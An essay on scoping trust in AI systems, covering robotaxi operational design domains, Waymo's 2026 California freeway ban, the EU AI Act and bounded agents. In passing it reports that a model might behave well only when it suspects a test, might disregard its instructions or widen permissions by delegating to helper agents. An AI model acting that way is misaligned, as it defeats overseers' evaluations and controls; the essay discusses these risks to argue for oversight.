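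Asking for confirmation is a reasonable precaution for one car at a broken light, but it works less well when the same event affects hundreds of cars. If 20 people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds, they can handle 40 a minute. If 400 cars ask at the same time, the last one waits ten minutes. The earlier calculation, in which pulling over did harm once in 10,000 uses, left this out because it treated every use as a separate event. Remote staff can also be wrong, like the assistant who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

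A robotaxi that stops can do harm without hitting anyone. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. If a stalled robotaxi delays a fire engine, the delay doesn't appear in the robotaxi's crash statistics.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having several fallbacks, each designed for a narrow set of conditions. In dense traffic, forward radar could trigger emergency braking. On a highway, cameras could look further ahead and the car could slow down gradually. A separate detector would determine which conditions applied, and they think it might be simple enough to build without AI. Telling a highway from a city street is easier than recognising everything that might appear on either. But the designers would still have to think of the right conditions. After the Cruise collision, the car needed to detect whether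 a person was underneath it.

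## Trust limited to a defined use

A robotaxi company can't list everything its cars might meet, but it can state where and when it wants people to rely on them. Such a claim adds conditions to three-place trust, in which one party trusts another to do a particular thing:

A trusts B to do X under conditions Y

The conditions make the claim easier to support. If they include dry weather, for example, nobody has to show how a robotaxi would handle a blizzard. But someone then has to notice when the conditions no longer hold.

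### Trust as a relation with conditions

The idea of trust limited to a defined use is older than AI. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier described trust as one person entrusting another with something valuable, such as a child or a secret. Baier also distinguished trust from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours could rely on his regular habits to tell the time. If he overslept, they might be disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley explained the difference by arguing that people trust someone to do something when they believe that person has a commitment to do it and rely on them to keep that commitment.

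A machine has no goodwill and makes no promises, so it isn't obvious that anyone can trust it in this sense. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, propose a narrower notion called contractual trust. A contract is any behaviour people expect of a system, written down or not. A person trusts a system to keep a contract if they believe it can and accept that they may suffer if it doesn't. The same person can trust a chatbot to translate a letter and distrust it on the dose of a medicine, because these are separate contracts.

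Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if it depends on the system's real ability to keep the contract. If a passenger's trust in a robotaxi would stay the same however much someone secretly worsened its braking, that trust must come from something else, such as the car's smart interior.

A contract with conditions can be written as

if Y, then X

This is easy to keep when Y is rare. A car that only has to drive safely on empty, dry roads at noon will hardly ever break its contract, but hardly anyone will have a use for it. The contract also leaves open what should happen when Y fails, so a useful one needs a second part:

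if not Y, then F

where F is a safe fallback. The second part covers everything outside Y, including situations that nobody has thought of. A limited scope therefore doesn't take a system out of the open world. It reduces what the system has to do there, from performing the whole task well to recognising that it should stop and then stopping safely.

### What a limited permission needs

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft letters for patients going home. The hospital first has to describe this use precisely enough for people to tell what falls outside it. The description "drafts letters in English for adult patients, from the hospital's own records, for a doctor to edit and sign" excludes children, other languages and unsigned letters, while "helps with paperwork" is too vague.

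The hospital then needs evidence about that use. A high score on a medical exam wouldn't show whether the model leaves out a changed prescription when it summarises forty pages of notes. Doctors would have to compare its summaries with real records, including long and badly written ones.

Once the model is in use, staff need a way to notice changes in how it is used or how well it performs. Somebody may start pasting in children's records, or a new version of the model may make more mistakes on the same kind of letter. Hospitals and manufacturers often neglect this step. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous position paper from 2026, cites a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US regulator. The documents for only 62 contained a forward-looking study of how the device performed after release.

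Someone also has to be responsible for the letters, and someone must have the power to stop the model. The hospital should decide in advance what would trigger a shutdown, and keep enough staff to write letters by hand. Otherwise, a manager who discovers a fault may leave the model running because the wards can't cope without it.

Alglave (2026, *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*) adds that patients need a workable way to challenge a mistake and have it corrected. Alglave also points out that the decision to trust belongs to the user. A hospital that meets all of these requirements gives its patients reasons to rely on the letters, but a patient may still refuse.

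### How California defines a scope for cars

For a self-driving car, the description of the use is its operational design domain. California's legal definition covers the geographic area, type of road, speed, weather, time of day and other constraints. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with a state regulator, contains the company's domain as California approved it on November 21, 2025:

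| Condition | Waymo's domain |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types that its services can reach, including freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | Rain, fog and other conditions, but no driverless trips when snow or ice is widespread on the road |
| Time | Day and night |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California |

Only the map had changed since an earlier approval in March 2025. The domain is an upper limit, so Waymo can choose to run its cars in a smaller area or keep them off the road in bad weather.

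On April 28, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for permits to deploy autonomous vehicles. Under *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must identify the domain in which its cars will drive themselves and certify that they are designed to be incapable of doing so outside it. It must also list conditions in which the cars can't operate reliably, or explain how they will safely stop driving themselves. The rules name snow, fog, black ice and construction zones as examples.

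The company supports its application with a safety case, a structured argument that the cars are safe enough for this domain. The argument has to cover faults such as a broken sensor, hazards that arise when everything works as designed, risks specific to AI, cybersecurity, and how the company runs its fleet. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single safety standard exists for automated driving. Companies therefore state which standards and methods they used and describe how their evidence supports the case. They don't have to submit all the evidence, which may be highly technical and very long.

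They also have to drive a minimum distance. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of ordinary-sized vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a service. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious injury would show only that the rate is below

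3 ÷ 50,000 = 60 per million miles

which is nearly 300 times the human benchmark of 0.21. The mileage can expose a car that drives badly every day, but the case for its safety has to rest on other evidence.

A company needs new approval, and usually another 25,000 test miles, to add a type of road, an area or a different vehicle, to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or to remove a restriction. New software isn't on that list, so an update can change how the cars behave without changing the approved scope, as happened when Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses.

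Officials can also shrink the scope for a few hours. If there is a fire, for example, emergency officials can send a company the boundaries of an exclusion zone, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave the zone or avoid it. The cars don't need to detect the fire themselves, but the zone won't be clear at once, because a car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers more than two miles in two minutes.

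For longer-lasting problems, the DMV can restrict a permit by area, road type, weather or hours of operation, and it can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company gets the permission back once it submits data that satisfies the DMV that the problem is resolved.

### A year on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and eventually offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. In April 2026, six of its cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and seven more did so around San Francisco in May. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the software had repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones.

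Waymo restricted its freeway driving and, in June, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported that the fix was still "under development" and that the cars were still driving on surface streets.

Waymo later resumed freeway rides. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco highway, and a video of it spread on social media.

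The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on November 11. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the construction zone incidents were an imminent hazard and had happened again despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The order didn't become public until November 17, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

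The order covered only California, but Waymo voluntarily stopped freeway rides in its other markets on the same day. This mattered because the same kind of failure had occurred in Phoenix, where California's regulator has no authority. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

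On November 19, Waymo filed a recall for cars that might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Claims Journal reported that the company was still working on a remedy and knew of no resulting collisions or injuries. Filing before a remedy exists is normal, because US rules require manufacturers to report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. In the meantime, the narrower scope protected road workers by keeping the cars off freeways. Waymo could make that change in a day, whereas the software failure seen in spring had happened again in autumn.

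### What the freeway ban could and couldn't separate

The ban shows that a regulator can withdraw permission for one type of road without withdrawing it for others. Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, where the company had a strong safety record. Without this option, the DMV would have had to either stop the whole service or let the cars keep driving among road workers. The DMV also acted before anyone was hurt, in response to incidents that would not have appeared in a count of crashes.

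The case also shows how much a short description can leave out. The domain in Waymo's filing included freeways but did not mention closures or work zones. Because a closed lane is still part of a freeway on a map, someone could read the filing as allowing the cars to drive through a work zone wherever other traffic is allowed, or as covering only open roads.

Adding "except closed lanes" would have made the document clearer, but it wouldn't have kept the cars out of those lanes, because a car must recognise a closed lane to obey the exception, and these cars had failed to do so. A boundary works much better if someone can check it without relying on the ability that may fail.

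| Boundary | How to check it without the car's own perception |
|---|---|
| No freeways | Compare the car's position with a map |
| No trips after midnight | Use a clock |
| No entry to an emergency zone | Use the boundaries that officials sent |
| No widespread snow | Use weather reports, which may be late |
| No closed lanes | Use a list of closures, if road crews keep it up to date |
| No junctions where an officer is directing traffic | Usually impossible |

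Boundaries that are easy to check are also crude. California had to ban Waymo's cars from all freeways to keep them out of a few closed stretches. With a reliable, live list of closures, the DMV could have set a much narrower restriction, but a crew that forgot to report a closure would then put itself in danger.

It is also unclear whether passengers are safer without freeways. Some trips now take longer and cross more junctions, where cars meet pedestrians and turning traffic. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it can't show whether avoiding them is safer.

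The year's events also show that permission can be restored too early. After the spring incidents, Waymo took corrective steps and returned to the freeways, but its cars entered a work zone again. The rules require data that satisfies the DMV but don't specify how many closures the cars must first handle without a mistake.

### Why the boundary is harder to draw around a language model

A robotaxi's position on a map shows whether it is on a freeway. No comparable signal separates the questions a chatbot should answer from the ones it shouldn't, because both arrive as text and the model can reply fluently to either.

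Suppose a bank allows its chatbot to discuss only bank accounts, and uses a second model to filter out everything else. Customers send a million messages a day, 5% of them about other subjects. If the filter misjudges 1% of each kind, the chatbot will answer 500 messages a day that it should have refused and refuse 9,500 that it should have answered. Some messages don't clearly belong to either kind. "Can I skip my heart pills this month to make the loan payment?" is about money, but a wrong answer could kill the customer.

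Even a well-drawn subject boundary may not match the model's abilities, which can differ sharply between tasks that look alike. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a field experiment in which AI improved the speed and quality of management consultants' work on many tasks. But on one complex problem, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The 2023 experiment used GPT-4, and newer models may well solve that problem, but they can be uneven too. Mythos 5, for instance, was much better at judging an attack than at refraining from one.

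Users also change what they use a system for. A student who has a chatbot check an essay one day may ask it about a rash the next, without opening a different program or telling anyone. A robotaxi passenger can't change the use this way, because the car won't accept a destination outside its service area.

For an AI agent, it is often easier to limit what the system can do than what people may talk to it about. Alglave describes "bounded" agents, which work with a fixed set of tools, a fixed view of the user's data and fixed rules for when to stop. In Alglave's example, a grandmother uses an agent to renew her passport. It might have access to her old passport, her phone's camera and the application form, but not to her bank account. It also shouldn't be able to widen its permissions by handing work to another agent. If P stands for a set of permissions, each handover has to satisfy

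P(helper) ⊆ P(agent that delegates)

No helper can then do anything that the first agent couldn't, however long the chain. Conventional software can enforce this limit, which matters because language models may disregard their instructions, as Alglave notes.

Limits on tools still leave gaps. It may be reasonable to let an agent read a medical record, or to let it send an email, but an agent with both permissions can send the record to a stranger. Alglave also considers agents that are allowed to take on new tools and roles within general rules, and expects them to be harder to control than bounded agents, which are already hard to control.

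### Intended purpose and general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act regulates both particular uses and general models. Many of its duties depend on a system's intended purpose, which is the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If the purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the provider must manage the risks, make human oversight possible and monitor the system after release.

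This approach doesn't fit a model that people can use for almost anything. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it defines by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Their developers must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply regardless of what a particular customer does with the model.

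A company that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can take on a provider's duties. For example, a recruitment agency that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants has changed the system's purpose, so it becomes responsible for showing that the ranking system meets the high-risk rules. The original provider normally has to give the agency information, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

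The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Under that proposal, the duties for uses such as recruitment would start by December 2027.

The Act makes someone answerable when a business changes how an AI system is used, which is an advantage over rules for models alone. It does less about private users. A person at home who asks a general chatbot about chest pain takes on no duties under the Act, and the provider may never have intended the chatbot for medical advice. The rules for general-purpose models still apply, but nobody has to show that the chatbot is good at recognising heart attacks.

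### Permission for one use at a time

*The Open-Box Fallacy* proposes a stricter system for sensitive fields such as health care, credit and criminal justice. Regulators would authorise particular deployments, never a model in general. Each authorisation would have to cover a stated domain, allow independent checks of the outputs, require monitoring after release, name an accountable party, let affected people appeal, and set out triggers and procedures for withdrawal.

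Each requirement gets a score of 1 if the deployment meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The deployment can go ahead only if

min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆) = 1

where v₁ to v₆ are the scores. A credit system that met every requirement except the right to appeal would average 0.83, which looks respectable, but its minimum would be 0. The rule prevents a company from making up for a missing safeguard with better test results.

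The formula could also block useful systems. The paper's illustrative ratings score the regulation of autonomous vehicles and critical infrastructure high on monitoring but low on appeals, because pedestrians and other outsiders have little say. If a regulator counted that low score as a zero on a required safeguard, it would have to refuse robotaxis even if they injured very few people. Regulators would need to decide which safeguards to require in each field, because the formula can't determine that.

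The paper argues mainly against the view that nobody should authorise an AI system until people can explain how it works inside. It compares AI with surgery, where patients let surgeons operate without a theory of how a surgeon's brain makes decisions, because exams, supervision, records of results and the threat of losing a licence give them other evidence. The comparison supports limited permission, since a licence covers a defined role. But unlike a surgeon, an AI model can be replaced overnight, so an AI licence would have to specify the version or require new tests after every update that could matter.

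The comparison is also weaker for a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. External evidence about its use would then be misleading, and looking inside the model might be the best way to detect the problem. According to the paper, inspection may be necessary for detecting hidden aims, but it is not enough. The paper cites a clinical study in which researchers could find information about a hazard inside a model 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it.

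### Who enforces the scope

A critic could object that a limited scope only moves the problem, because people who no longer have to trust a car everywhere still have to trust whoever decides where it may go. In California that is the DMV, which relies partly on the company's own description of its evidence and may not discover a weakness until cars have driven into a work zone.

This is true, but the enforcer's task can be much easier than the system's. A regulator who can't judge whether a neural network handles traffic cones correctly can still check whether the company's cars are on a freeway. Road crews, police officers and other drivers can also see a robotaxi in a closed lane, and anyone with a phone can film it. The DMV can consult outside experts about a safety case.

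The objection is stronger for language models, because usually only the user and the company that runs the model can see a conversation. A regulator may never learn that people are using a homework assistant as a therapist. The company could measure how many conversations fall outside the declared use, as *The Open-Box Fallacy* suggests, but it would have a financial reason to interpret that use broadly. More checking would also mean less privacy for users.

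Models with downloadable weights are even harder to limit to a defined use, since their developers can't withdraw copies that people already have. The paper proposes that whoever builds such a model into a consequential service should be responsible for it. This is workable for a hospital, which has an address, a licence and patients who can complain. It does little about an anonymous criminal with their own copy, or a person who privately relies on one for medical advice.

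### What a narrow scope costs

People value general language models because they can use them for tasks no developer listed. If every use needed its own evidence and permission, most of those uses would never get them. Some of the losses would be serious. For example, a villager with no doctor nearby might be better off with an unapproved chatbot's advice than with none.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* replies that training a model for many purposes doesn't give anyone authority to use it for all of them. The same model could be used without permission for everyday drafting but need permission before it diagnoses patients on its own. Limiting use this way keeps much of the model's value, because most requests have low stakes and users can often check the result. The permitted uses can also expand as evidence arrives, much as Waymo added cities and then freeways.

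The reply works less well where nobody can say what a good output is. The paper proposes refusing autonomous use in any sensitive field that has no plausible way to check outputs, while still allowing a named person to use the model for advice. This protects people only if that person actually checks the advice. An official who has to approve 200 recommendations a day may just sign them, leaving the model to make the decisions in practice.

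Under either reply, a safe and valuable use that isn't listed may still have to wait until somebody pays for the evidence, and a small charity is less able to pay than a bank. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake could do, so it is easier to justify for a system that decides on parole than for one that suggests names for pets.

### When people trust beyond the scope

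Users can ignore a scope even when a company has defined it carefully. Someone who has received fifty good answers about cooking has some reason to expect a good answer about medicine, especially since both are written in the same confident prose. The consultants in the experiment could have solved the complex problem by themselves, and probably did worse because they relied on a tool that had helped them with other tasks.

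Warnings are the easiest response. California requires companies that sell self-driving cars to private owners to explain the cars' limits, and each owner has to accept an agreement about those limits before first using the system. But people often accept agreements without reading them, and an owner who did read this one may not remember the limits when driving in fog two years later.

The same rules provide a stronger protection by requiring that cars be unable to drive themselves outside their domain. If that works, a passenger's excessive trust does no harm, because the car won't start the trip. It fails when the car can't detect the boundary, as in the closed lanes.

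Developers can limit a language model's actions to a defined use by restricting its access. An agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, however much its user trusts it. Developers can't fully limit how people use a model's advice, because the harm happens after the user has read the answer. A chatbot could state its limits when they matter, for instance by answering a question about chest pain with the emergency number instead of a diagnosis. But it would first have to recognise that "I feel a bit tight after dinner" may describe chest pain.
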